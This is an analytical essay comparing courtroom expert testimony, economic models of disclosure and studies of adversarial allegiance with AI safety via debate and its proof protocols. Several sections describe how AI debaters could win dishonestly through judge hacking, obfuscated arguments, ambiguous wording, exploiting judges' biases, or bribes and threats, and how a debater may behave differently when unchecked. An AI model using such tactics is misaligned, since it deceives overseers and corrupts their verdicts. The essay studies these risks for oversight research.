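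Another critic, Bernstein, had studied law in Germany and agreed with much of Langbein's praise. But his *Whose Advantage After All?* (1988) called the image of the German civil judge as an investigator "a chimera". If neither party disputes a fact, the judge generally has to accept it, even when the judge thinks it's false. The judge can call only witnesses whom a party has named, and can question them only about the facts for which that party named them. But the court can order expert evidence without a party's request, so Bernstein's correction weakens Langbein's general picture of judges gathering facts much more than it does his account of experts.

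Bohlander thought both sides had made mistakes. Langbein had said that lawyers guide the judge towards useful lines of inquiry, but Bohlander said the judge mostly guides the lawyers, many of whom couldn't conduct a case without hints. He agreed with Langbein that lawyers normally don't search for evidence their clients don't know about. In his experience as a judge, it hadn't happened "even once". German judges almost never search for documents themselves, because a party might treat that as a sign of bias. The parties also have nothing like American pre-trial discovery. So a German court would probably have a more trustworthy toxicologist, but it might never learn that the manufacturer's rat study existed.

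Others doubted that Americans could adopt the German system even if it was better. Oscar Chase argued that that system conflicts with American culture. Langbein (1997) replied in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law* that such arguments use stereotypes to protect an unjust and inefficient American system.

Bohlander answered the worry that experts become secret judges by saying he never felt that one had taken over his decision. If a report was unclear or failed to persuade him, he could send it back or find another expert. German judges also see many similar cases and get better at reading the reports over time, while a juror usually has no such experience. He asked what the alternative would be, and whether judges should study medicine before hearing negligence cases.

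This answers the objection only partly. A judge can send back a confusing report, but a clear and persuasive report may be wrong, and Bohlander's test wouldn't detect the error. Experience with earlier reports helps only if the judge sometimes finds out which were wrong. Buse writes in a guide that experts' opinions often shape decisions more than pages of legal argument do. In the United States, where judges seldom appoint experts, Timmerbeil cites a study in which the decision followed the court's expert in 56 of 58 cases. We can't tell from this figure whether the judges and jurors deferred blindly, because they could have agreed just as often if the experts were good.

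### How can a novice choose between experts?

Philosophers have studied the same problem without assuming any particular legal system. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice who can't assess a subject directly can ever have good reason to believe one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He thinks the novice sometimes can.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can consider: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. In the solvent case, a juror might learn that most kidney specialists agree with the epidemiologist or that the toxicologist has testified for the same company 40 times.

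Goldman thinks debating performance can be indirect evidence of who knows more, though not strong evidence. A novice who doesn't understand the experts' reasons may still notice that one of them answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also answer quickly and smoothly when they are wrong, so he warns that a novice has to be very careful with such signs. Opposing lawyers in court and training in AI debate both aim to improve this kind of performance.

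Adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose expert *X* believes a claim *H*, and expert *Y* agrees. Goldman shows that *Y*'s agreement supports *H* only if *Y* would be more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it's false. If *Y* would agree 90% of the time when *X* is right and 30% of the time when *X* is wrong, *Y*'s agreement triples the odds that *H* is true. If *Y* would agree 90% of the time in either case, perhaps because *Y* was *X*'s student, the agreement adds no evidence. Two copies of one AI model may likewise agree whether or not a claim is true, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

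A good track record seems more promising, but a novice needs some way to check it. Goldman observes that a novice who can't assess a claim when it is made can sometimes check it easily later. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can watch the sky on the predicted day to see if the astronomer was right. Experts on causation rarely have a record that can be checked this way, because no later event reveals what damaged a particular woman's kidneys.

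Scott Brewer is more pessimistic in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He goes through the methods that non-scientist judges and jurors might use to evaluate experts. They lack the training to assess the science directly. They can apply general standards of good reasoning, but an expert can reason logically from a false scientific premise. Behaviour is a poor guide because witnesses can rehearse. Comparing qualifications is also difficult, because opposing experts often have similar ones and someone outside the field can't tell whether ten years in one laboratory count for more than a professorship elsewhere.

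Brewer concludes that a non-expert's choice between scientific experts is often unjustified, even when it happens to be right. He considers such a choice arbitrary, and thinks people are entitled to something better from a court that can take away their money or freedom. He would prefer that the same person have both the scientific training and the legal authority to decide. A court-appointed expert wouldn't be enough, since the judge would still have to decide whether to believe the report. Some Americans proposed a similar "science court" staffed by experts, but Timmerbeil thinks hiring qualified people in so many fields and teaching them basic law would be too expensive except for large cases.

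### What if the judge has to check only one small step?

Irving and colleagues designed AI debate so that the judge wouldn't have to compare two whole bodies of expertise. In their example with prime numbers, the judge checks only one number at the end. Hand's objection doesn't apply to that last step, because the judge is competent to do it and doesn't need to consider anyone's manner or qualifications.

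The judge still has to know that the whole answer depends on that step. This is easy when counting primes, because anyone can see that the counts for the two halves of a range must add up to the count for the whole. Suppose the debaters in the solvent case narrow their disagreement to whether the plaintiff's exposure exceeded 50 units, and her recorded exposure was 40. The judge can compare 40 with 50, but would need toxicology to know that 50 is the right threshold and that nothing else about her, such as an earlier illness, would lower it.

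If the opponent doesn't attack that threshold, the judge can infer that it's probably sound, because an able opponent who wanted to win would have attacked it if it were wrong. This is again what Goldman calls indirect evidence, since the judge is relying on how the debaters behaved. The inference fails if the opponent missed the error or couldn't explain it to someone without training.

A judge's errors can also matter more when everything depends on one step. Suppose a correct argument has 20 steps, and the judge has fixed misconceptions that would lead them to reject one true step in 20 on average. If these errors are independent across steps, there's about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the judge would wrongly reject at least one step in the argument. A dishonest opponent who knows the judge well can attack that step. Under the rule that a debater loses after one exposed flaw, the honest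 debater then loses, even though the judge would assess 95% of individual steps correctly. The honest debater could try breaking that step into simpler ones, but this works only if the simpler steps don't trigger the same misconception.

Checking one step therefore removes the need to judge the experts' whole field, but the judge still needs a reason to trust the process behind that step. AI researchers have an answer to Brewer that courts mostly lack. They can run many debates on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, then count how often the judge is right. This gives them a track record for the whole procedure instead of for one expert. If a certain kind of judge is right 95% of the time, people have some justification for accepting its next verdict, even if it couldn't explain the subject.

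Courts can seldom build such a record because they rarely find out afterwards who was telling the truth. AI researchers can build one, but only on questions they can already answer, and they want to use debate on the others. A debater may also behave differently when nobody can check its answers, or become better at exploiting the judge after the test. Hand and Brewer's argument is weaker against AI debate than against jury trials, as long as the test questions closely resemble the real ones and the debaters haven't changed much since the test.

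### When the verdict is also the reward

Critics of the courts worry that experts adapt their testimony to please whoever hires them. The corresponding worry in AI debate is about training, where the judge's verdict is the reward. Because the verdict is the only signal, training rewards a debater equally for winning with good evidence and for winning with a confident tone.

If writing in numbered points raises the judge's confidence by five percentage points whether or not the answer is true, debaters will learn to do it. If the weakness is more serious, they may learn to defend false answers successfully. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. It can happen without anyone intending it, as it did when the wordy critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to exploit the judge's preference for long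 answers without being told about it.

When a debater numbers its points to seem more persuasive, its opponent may limit the damage by doing the same or by pointing out that numbering proves nothing. But some tricks probably help a false answer more than a true one. Making an argument impossible to follow, for example, may greatly help a debater defending a falsehood but does little for one defending the truth.

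Tullock's complaint about wasted spending also applies to some forms of training. If researchers randomly assign opposite answers to the two sides, half of the model's arguments will be for the wrong answer. The model practices making falsehoods convincing and is rewarded for it. Opposing experts in a lawsuit are different people, but in self-play a single model learns both roles and may later answer users' questions with no opponent present. Experiments on trained debaters are needed to determine whether this makes the model more misleading in practice.

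A single neutral AI adviser would still be rewarded for persuasion if people trained it on the judge's approval. Bohlander says that German experts work carefully because a disappointed judge may not appoint them again. But if the judge can't tell a good report from one that only looks good, experts can win reappointment by making their reports look good. German courts have some protection from this because their experts learned their subject and professional standards before any judge saw their work. Langbein's system depends on having such people available. AI developers are still trying to produce an adviser that reliable, and the judge's approval is one of their main tools for doing so.

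## Does opposition of interests force the truth out?

Economists have studied when a judge can learn the truth from two better-informed people who only want to win. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about lying. In some models, nobody can state a falsehood. In others, people can lie freely, or lying is more burdensome than telling the truth.

### When nobody can lie

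Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the best-known optimistic result in 1986. In their model of verifiable disclosure, the parties may withhold facts but can't state false ones. As Boudreau and McCubbins summarize the result, even an unsophisticated decision-maker will become fully informed if the litigants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose the solvent case involves three test reports and both sides have all of them. The judge starts at even odds that the solvent caused the woman's disease. A rat study showing kidney damage doubles those odds. A urine test showing that the solvent entered her body triples them. Measurements showing little solvent in her workplace air divide them by four. Someone who read all three reports would arrive at odds of 2 × 3 ÷ 4, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

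A naive judge accepts whatever she sees and never wonders what is missing. If only the manufacturer speaks, it shows her the air measurements and she ends at 20%. If only the woman's lawyer speaks, the judge sees the other two reports and ends at about 86%. If both speak, every report helps one of them, so the judge sees all three and ends at 60%, even though she is naive.

The argument works even when the facts are interdependent and nobody can say which side a particular report helps. If the judge is about to settle on any figure other than 60%, the figure the full evidence supports, one side would prefer 60% and can get it by handing over everything. The other side can't undo this by making up a fourth report.

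A sceptical judge can sometimes learn the truth without an opposing party. If the manufacturer shows her only one of its three reports, she can infer that the other two would hurt its case, but only if she knows they exist.

The opponent also has to be able to get the evidence. If the manufacturer never published the rat study and the woman's lawyer can't obtain it, the judge sees only the urine test and the air measurements. The odds in her favor are then 3 ÷ 4, a probability of 43%, and she loses a case she would have won on the full evidence, even though the two sides' interests are as opposed as before.

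AI debate satisfies some of these conditions better than a trial does. In the debates that Michael and colleagues studied, both sides worked from the same story, neither could fake quotes, and one side's gain was the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that if debates weren't zero-sum, debaters would have a reason to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. But debaters can still say false things about what a quote means.

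### When lying costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication in which speakers can lie without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Boudreau and McCubbins apply the idea to two experts who both know the answer to a question. One gains if the listener answers correctly and the other gains if she answers wrongly, but she doesn't know which is which.

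A listener might decide to believe two experts whenever they agree. The expert who wants her to be wrong will then always contradict the other. She'll hear one say "A" and the other "B" whichever is true, so she learns nothing and should answer as if neither had spoken. People did better than this in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, partly because the experts told the truth more often than the theory predicts.

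A small clue about the experts' motives would help a decision maker. If she's 60% sure that the first expert is on her side, she can follow that expert and be right 60% of the time. This is why a juror would want to know who is paying a witness.

When an AI debate randomly assigns the answers to copies of the same model, the judge can't tell which answer is true from who defends it. She can learn only from what the debaters say, and only if they make claims that she can check or that are harder to make when false.

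### When false evidence costs more than true evidence

Trials fall between these two models. An expert can't easily invent a published study, but can choose a favourable one and stretch its meaning. Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi (1996) asked whether jurors could still reach the right answer when each side pays for its evidence and shows only the parts that help its case. The example below is based on their argument but uses a simpler formula and invented numbers.

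Suppose 80% of the relevant studies favour the woman, so the truth favours her with a weight of 0.8. Examining a study costs $1,000 (*c*). Her lawyer has to examine 1.25 studies on average to find a favourable one, at a cost of *c*/0.8, or $1,250. The manufacturer has to examine five, at a cost of *c*/0.2, or $5,000. Her lawyer shows the judge *a* studies that favour her, and the manufacturer shows *b* studies that favour its side. The judge counts them, so her chance of winning $1 million (*V*) is her share of the studies shown, *a*/(*a* + *b*).

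Each side keeps adding studies until another one would cost as much as it gains. One more study raises the woman's share by about *b*/(*a* + *b*)², and one more for the manufacturer raises its share by about *a*/(*a* + *b*)². They therefore stop when

*V* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = *c*/0.8 and *V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*)² = *c*/0.2.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *a*/*b* = 4, so the woman's share is 0.8. Her lawyer shows 128 studies and the manufacturer shows 32. Each side examined 160 and hid the unfavorable ones, but the two selections cancel out, and a judge who only counts the studies shown gets the right proportion.

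Now suppose the manufacturer finds consultants who will produce favourable studies for half the price, and then others who will do it for what it costs the woman's lawyer to find real ones.

| Manufacturer's cost per study | Studies for the woman | Studies against her | Her share | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 128 | 32 | 0.80 | $160,000 |
| $2,500 | 178 | 89 | 0.67 | $222,000 |
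| $1,250 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | $250,000 |

The judge learns less as misleading evidence gets cheaper, even though she sees more studies and both sides spend more. In the last row, she sees 400 studies and learns nothing from them. The contest leads her toward the truth only while misleading evidence costs more than true evidence. A judge who knew both sides' costs could correct for them, but she would need to know how easy it is to produce a misleading study in toxicology.

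Unequal stakes can have the same effect. If a verdict for the woman would lead other workers to sue, the manufacturer could lose $4 million rather than $1 million. It would then produce as many studies as she does, even though each costs it $5,000, and her share would again be 0.5.

Two AI debaters have equal stakes, since one's gain is the other's loss. But a language model can write a false paragraph about as easily as a true one. Without an opponent that can expose false claims, AI debate would therefore resemble the last row of the table. When OpenAI claims that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, it is partly claiming that an opponent makes lying difficult.

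### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral

The illustration assumes that both sides want to search for evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider how to motivate people to do so when the employer can base their pay only on the final decision.

Evidence may exist for the woman and against her, and a neutral investigator might find either, both or neither. Strong evidence on both sides may cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. A bonus for changing the decision therefore doesn't reward a thorough search for both kinds of evidence, and it gives an investigator who has found both a reason to hide one. If the employer instead hires two advocates, and pays one if the decision goes for the woman and the other if it goes against her, each has a reason to search. The employer gets more effort but has to accept partisanship.

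In 1998, Hyun Song Shin compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedure and found that the adversarial one can do better even if a neutral arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on whichever party is more likely to have evidence.

Suppose, for example, that the woman's exposure was equally likely to have been high or low, and that nobody can fake exposure records. If it was low, the manufacturer can prove it 90% of the time. If it was high, she can prove it 30% of the time. When neither side produces proof, the judge can conclude that the exposure was probably high, because the manufacturer would usually have been able to prove a low one. The probability that it was high is then 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, and a judge who reasons this way is wrong in only 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator who finds the records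 60% of the time, whatever they show, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and so is wrong in 20% of all cases.

Boudreau and McCubbins nevertheless list Shin among the scholars who think competition helps only under certain conditions. Here the condition is that the judge knows which side is better placed to prove its case. Two copies of one AI model with the same documents are equally well placed, so a judge learns little from which one stays silent.

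### How a debate narrows to one step

The economists' judge has to interpret the evidence herself. Designers of AI debate hope to leave the judge only one small thing to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a computer program and another reviews it.

The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one in the documentation. A person can now check which version the servers run without reading the rest of the program.

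The halving method that Irving and colleagues at OpenAI described for counting primes also works for any long sequence of calculations if no step is random. A dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds to settle.

Their theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory, rests on the standard fact that any such problem can be rewritten as a game between one player trying to make a formula true and another trying to make it false. The answer to the problem is "yes" exactly when the first player can win whatever the second does. A debate about the problem can then be a play of that game, with the judge applying the rules at the end.

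The full reason for the answer is the tree of all possible moves and replies, which may be far too large for anyone to read. The judge sees only one path through it, which is enough if both players are perfect, because a perfect player never gives away a winning position. The researchers compare the judge to a novice watching two masters play Go. The novice can't assess the moves but can count the score.

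The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Real debaters miss things, and small failures add up. If Bob has a 99% chance of picking the half with the mistake in each of 40 rounds, he will find the mistake in only about two debates out of three.

Opposed interests may not be necessary. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved IP = PSPACE, a theorem showing that a judge can settle the same class of problems as debate by putting random questions to one untrusted speaker. The proof turns the problem into algebra, where a false claim gives inconsistent answers to nearly all such questions, but human judgments don't come in algebraic form. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which cites Shamir's theorem, studies single-speaker methods for calculations that also consult an outside source of judgments. If researchers can make such methods practical,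 they could use random checks for some of the work they now want an opponent to do.

### Ambiguous words and arguments nobody can check

OpenAI tested early versions of debate with people playing the debaters. According to UK AISI, these studies found that malicious debaters could win with ambiguous language or obfuscation.

A debater might say that the solvent workers had "high" exposure. When the opponent objects that the woman's exposure was much lower than theirs, the debater says that "high" only meant above the background level. When the opponent later asks why such a small dose would harm anyone, the debater uses "high" to mean a dangerous dose, and neither statement looks false by itself.

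The OpenAI team addressed this by allowing cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater. The copy that first said "high" has to answer whether it meant more than 50 units, without having seen the later objections. If its answer conflicts with the debater's current claim, the judge can see the contradiction. A human witness remembers the whole trial, so a lawyer can only approximate this method by quoting an earlier deposition.

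Cross-examination can't extract what a debater doesn't know. The main example of an obfuscated argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from Beth Barnes's work at OpenAI, uses a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again. If only one statement were false in each round, he would have a one in 1,000 chance of guessing right three rounds in a row. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so questioning her doesn't help.

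Bob can truthfully object that there's a mistake somewhere. But the judge can't accept this as a refutation, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any correct argument too long to check. If the judge always sides with Alice, obfuscated arguments win, and if the judge always sides with Bob, many good arguments lose.

This reverses the balance of effort that the debate's designers hoped for. Alice can easily divide the numbers into ranges, but Bob would need an impossible calculation to refute her. A debater who expects to lose also has a motive to obfuscate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that a losing player may complicate the game to make the result less predictable, as people do in Go. A debater with a 10% chance of winning a clear debate would do better to turn it into a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't regard obfuscation as a purely theoretical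 problem, because they report that it arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Writing out the whole argument

Three of the same researchers had proposed a solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. Both debaters must work in polynomial time, so their effort grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and the judge does far less work than either.

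Under this approach, Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks it. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, so a person may need to check only one step of an argument that would take years to read.

This prevents the trick with the primes. To show by this method that no smaller number is a factor, Alice would have to write out a separate check for each candidate, and there are far too many for her to do that. She could write out the quick test instead, but she'd have to falsify one of its steps, and Bob could find the false step by running the test himself.

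Doubly-efficient debate requires a complete argument that can be written out. In the software example, the author would need to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method therefore applies to fewer problems than the PSPACE theorem seems to cover.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, restores the narrowing without requiring Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives each a probability. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a human judges the last one.

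In the primes example, Bob can say that one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so to earn much she has to show that he is badly wrong about a particular range. She doesn't know which range to choose, so she'll usually pick a statement that is true and that he rated at 90%. His error is then a tenth, and it shrinks to about a hundredth if she does the same thing again, so the trick earns her almost nothing.

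The researchers prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she knows the correct answers to the smaller claims she makes and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about those claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For example, eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to be worthless and count against the drug, the majority disappears. Each of the eight had a 25% chance of failing, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that all have to be right is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and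 it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and legal arguments, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. They are probably right about a group of studies on whether a solvent can damage kidneys. It's less clear that they are right about a lawsuit in which the plaintiff has to establish several separate things.

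If Alice can't find a stable way to divide up a correct argument, the protocol rejects it, because Bob can't tell it from an obfuscated one. Some true answers therefore lose, which the researchers regard as erring on the side of safety.

Even stable arguments can take a lot of computation to judge this way. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can change the score by as much as 1. In the researchers' bound on Bob's work, halving his error takes four times as much computation. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can divide each claim into only a few parts. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and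 trained models might need much less computation.

In July 2026 the researchers also published a corrected version of the proof after finding that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how they had defined stability.

### A judge who keeps making the same mistake

These methods concern what the debaters can compute, but they still depend on a person to judge the last claim correctly. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata consider what happens if that person makes systematic errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they conclude that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of judges with different biases might reduce the risk.

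Narrowing gives a dishonest debater many places to look for such an error. If a debate splits a claim into three parts, then splits each part the same way until it has done this five times, it can end at any of 243 statements. A judge who is right about 99% of them will still be wrong about two or three. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to know how well the judge does on the worst claims an opponent could reach.

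People's judgments seem to have patterns that a debater could learn. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 121 of 196 written verdicts favoured the debater who used a biased argument. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and the difficulty of checking claims without expertise among the main obstacles to human supervision of AI. A debater might also win without arguing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions bribes and threats, which can work if the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

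The proofs don't protect against this, because they treat human judgment as the source of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent it as an oracle, a device that a computer can consult and that always answers correctly. They prove that debate can lead to the conclusion that the judge's answers imply. If she'll wrongly accept the last claim in a prover-estimator debate, Bob scores better by predicting she'll accept it than by saying it's false.

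## What taking a side does to the evidence

In the economists' models, an advocate may hide a test report, but everyone who reads it understands it the same way. Psychologists have tested whether experts still interpret the same evidence the same way when they know which side is paying them. They use the term "adversarial allegiance" for experts' tendency to reach opinions that favour the side that hired them.

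### The same files, scored for different employers

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The researchers deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

The files came from US cases in which a state tries to confine a sex offender after his prison sentence because it considers him still dangerous. Often the only witnesses in such cases are opposing psychologists who have read much the same material. The experts received two days of free training on two scoring instruments and agreed to return some weeks later to score files for $400. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the files held genuine police, court and prison records, plus an interview transcript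 that the researchers had invented from those records.

Before scoring, each expert spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who was in on the experiment. When he played a defence lawyer, he remarked that not every sex offender poses a high risk. When he played a prosecutor, he said that his office brought to trial only a select group of offenders who were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at further paid work. According to a forensic psychologist's account, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), only four experts realised they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

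The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40 and requires the evaluator to judge, for example, whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence on a scale up to 12. It leaves less to judgment because it mostly counts facts such as earlier convictions.

The researchers expressed the gap between the two sides as *d*, the difference between the sides' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much experts on the same side differ. If *d* is 0, a prosecution expert and a defence expert chosen at random are equally likely to give the higher score. If *d* is 0.85 and the scores follow a bell curve, the prosecution expert gives the higher score about 73% of the time.

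On the PCL-R, prosecution experts gave scores averaging about three points higher than defence experts' scores in three of the four cases, with *d* between 0.55 and 0.85. The fourth offender had few psychopathic traits, so there was less room for the scores to differ. On the Static-99R, the gaps were smaller, with *d* between 0.14 and 0.42. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that none of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but the forensic psychologist's account reports that one of the four was.

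The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met at a trial. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard magazine (*Bias in the Court*) that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Six points can matter a great deal because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger.

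The comparison with 3% probably exaggerates the effect of taking sides, because it relies on the instrument's expected measurement error, and experts on the same side disagreed by more than that. In one case, the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34, so the lowest score came from someone working for the prosecution. If the scores on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.85, and the averages are three points apart, about 29% of pairs would show a gap of more than six points in the expected direction. With equal averages, about 14% still would. On this rough calculation, allegiance doubled the number of pairs with such large gaps, and ordinary disagreement accounts for the rest.

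Murrie stressed that some experts seemed unaffected, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers found no trait, such as experience, specialty or attitudes towards sex offenders, that set the swayed experts apart. They also ruled out a handful of extreme scorers as the explanation for the difference between the two sides. But each expert worked for only one side, so nobody knows how the same person would have scored for the other. A small shift by every expert could produce much the same averages as a larger shift by half of them.

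The experiment also had no group working for a court, so it measured how far apart the two sides' scores were but did not establish which side was closer to a fair score.

### Why opposing experts disagree

Partisan testimony can arise in at least three ways. Lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. Experts can drift towards their client's view without noticing. Experts can also slant an opinion on purpose, perhaps because they want more work.

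Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, which rules out selection as the cause of the gap. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that earlier studies of real trials couldn't rule it out. The experiment separates unconscious drift from deliberate slanting less clearly, because the lawyer had hinted at more work. Murrie and Boccaccini think either could play a role, depending on the expert and the situation. In follow-up surveys, the experts knew that allegiance existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Those in public institutions thought private practitioners were more vulnerable, and experienced evaluators blamed inexperience. These answers fit unconscious drift, but an expert who had slanted a score on purpose would probably give similar ones.

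The way lawyers choose experts can produce a large gap between the two sides' testimony, even if every expert is honest and nobody changes an opinion. Suppose toxicologists' opinions about the solvent follow a bell curve. If the woman's lawyer and the manufacturer each consult two toxicologists and call the more favourable one, the opinions the jury hears will be about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average. If each side consults five, the gap grows to about 2.3. The jury sees two experts from opposite ends of the field and may conclude that the whole field is divided.

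Experts also choose whom they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked forensic psychologists whose assignments they would accept in death-penalty cases. Of the 206 whose answers she analysed, 140 would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse all three. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Those 18 averaged 2.04 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, against 3.33 for the psychologists who would work for anyone. So there was some sorting by belief, but only towards the defence, and most respondents said they would work for either side. The survey did not ask what conclusions they would reach.

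In real trials, all these causes act together. Short describes a 2008 field study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 Texas trials, in which the gap on the PCL-R reached a *d* of 1.03. The difference between this figure and the experiment's 0.85 should not be attributed to selection alone, because the Texas sample was small and the conditions differed. Experts in real cases may deal with a lawyer for months and interview the offender themselves, while those in the experiment had 15 minutes and a fixed set of papers.

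An expert can also help a client without changing the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises research on how evaluators report Static-99R results. Defence evaluators preferred five-year reoffending rates and tended to include confidence intervals, which emphasise uncertainty. Prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk groups. Similarly, an epidemiologist can tell a jury that the solvent doubles the risk of kidney disease, while a toxicologist says that it adds one case per 10,000 workers. Both statements can be true, so a rule against false statements, which the economists' model of verifiable disclosure assumes, would not prevent either.

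### Allegiance needs room for interpretation

In 2016, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter tested whether allegiance depends on the quality of the evidence. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility, half working for each side, to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. Some read an interview full of suggestive questioning, which can distort a child's memory, and others read a much sounder one.

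The experts' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview was fairly sound. When the interview was plainly bad, experts for both sides focused on its faults. When it was better, prosecution experts focused on its strengths, while defence experts still focused on its weaknesses. The headline of Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses this finding.

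McAuliff and Arter also asked the experts for overall ratings of the interview and the child's accuracy. The retaining side made no significant difference to these ratings, and experts correctly rated the suggestive interview lower. But the retaining side did affect which facts they planned to talk about. A jury would hear those facts and might never hear the overall rating, on which the two experts roughly agreed.

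In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case and told each of them that the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim or the court had retained them. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly by side. But participants working for the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 and was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). All three groups leaned heavily towards evidence against the allegation. German standards encourage this by requiring experts to rule out other explanations first.

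Half of these participants also used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with three rival explanations, but it made no significant difference. Short's reminder about an expert's duty to the court didn't help either, although only 38 people took part in that test. In her larger experiment, with 82 participants, people who read material from one side's lawyer and expert did judge a police interrogation more in that side's favor.

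The effect isn't easy to reproduce. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier teams that used the same case materials and letters from opposing lawyers, but only one team produced allegiance. Most of these later experiments are weaker tests than the one Murrie and colleagues ran, because they used students or people playing experts, who had little money or reputation at stake. Together, the studies suggest that taking a side often changes which evidence an expert emphasises, and that it changes the expert's conclusion mainly where the conclusion depends on judgment.

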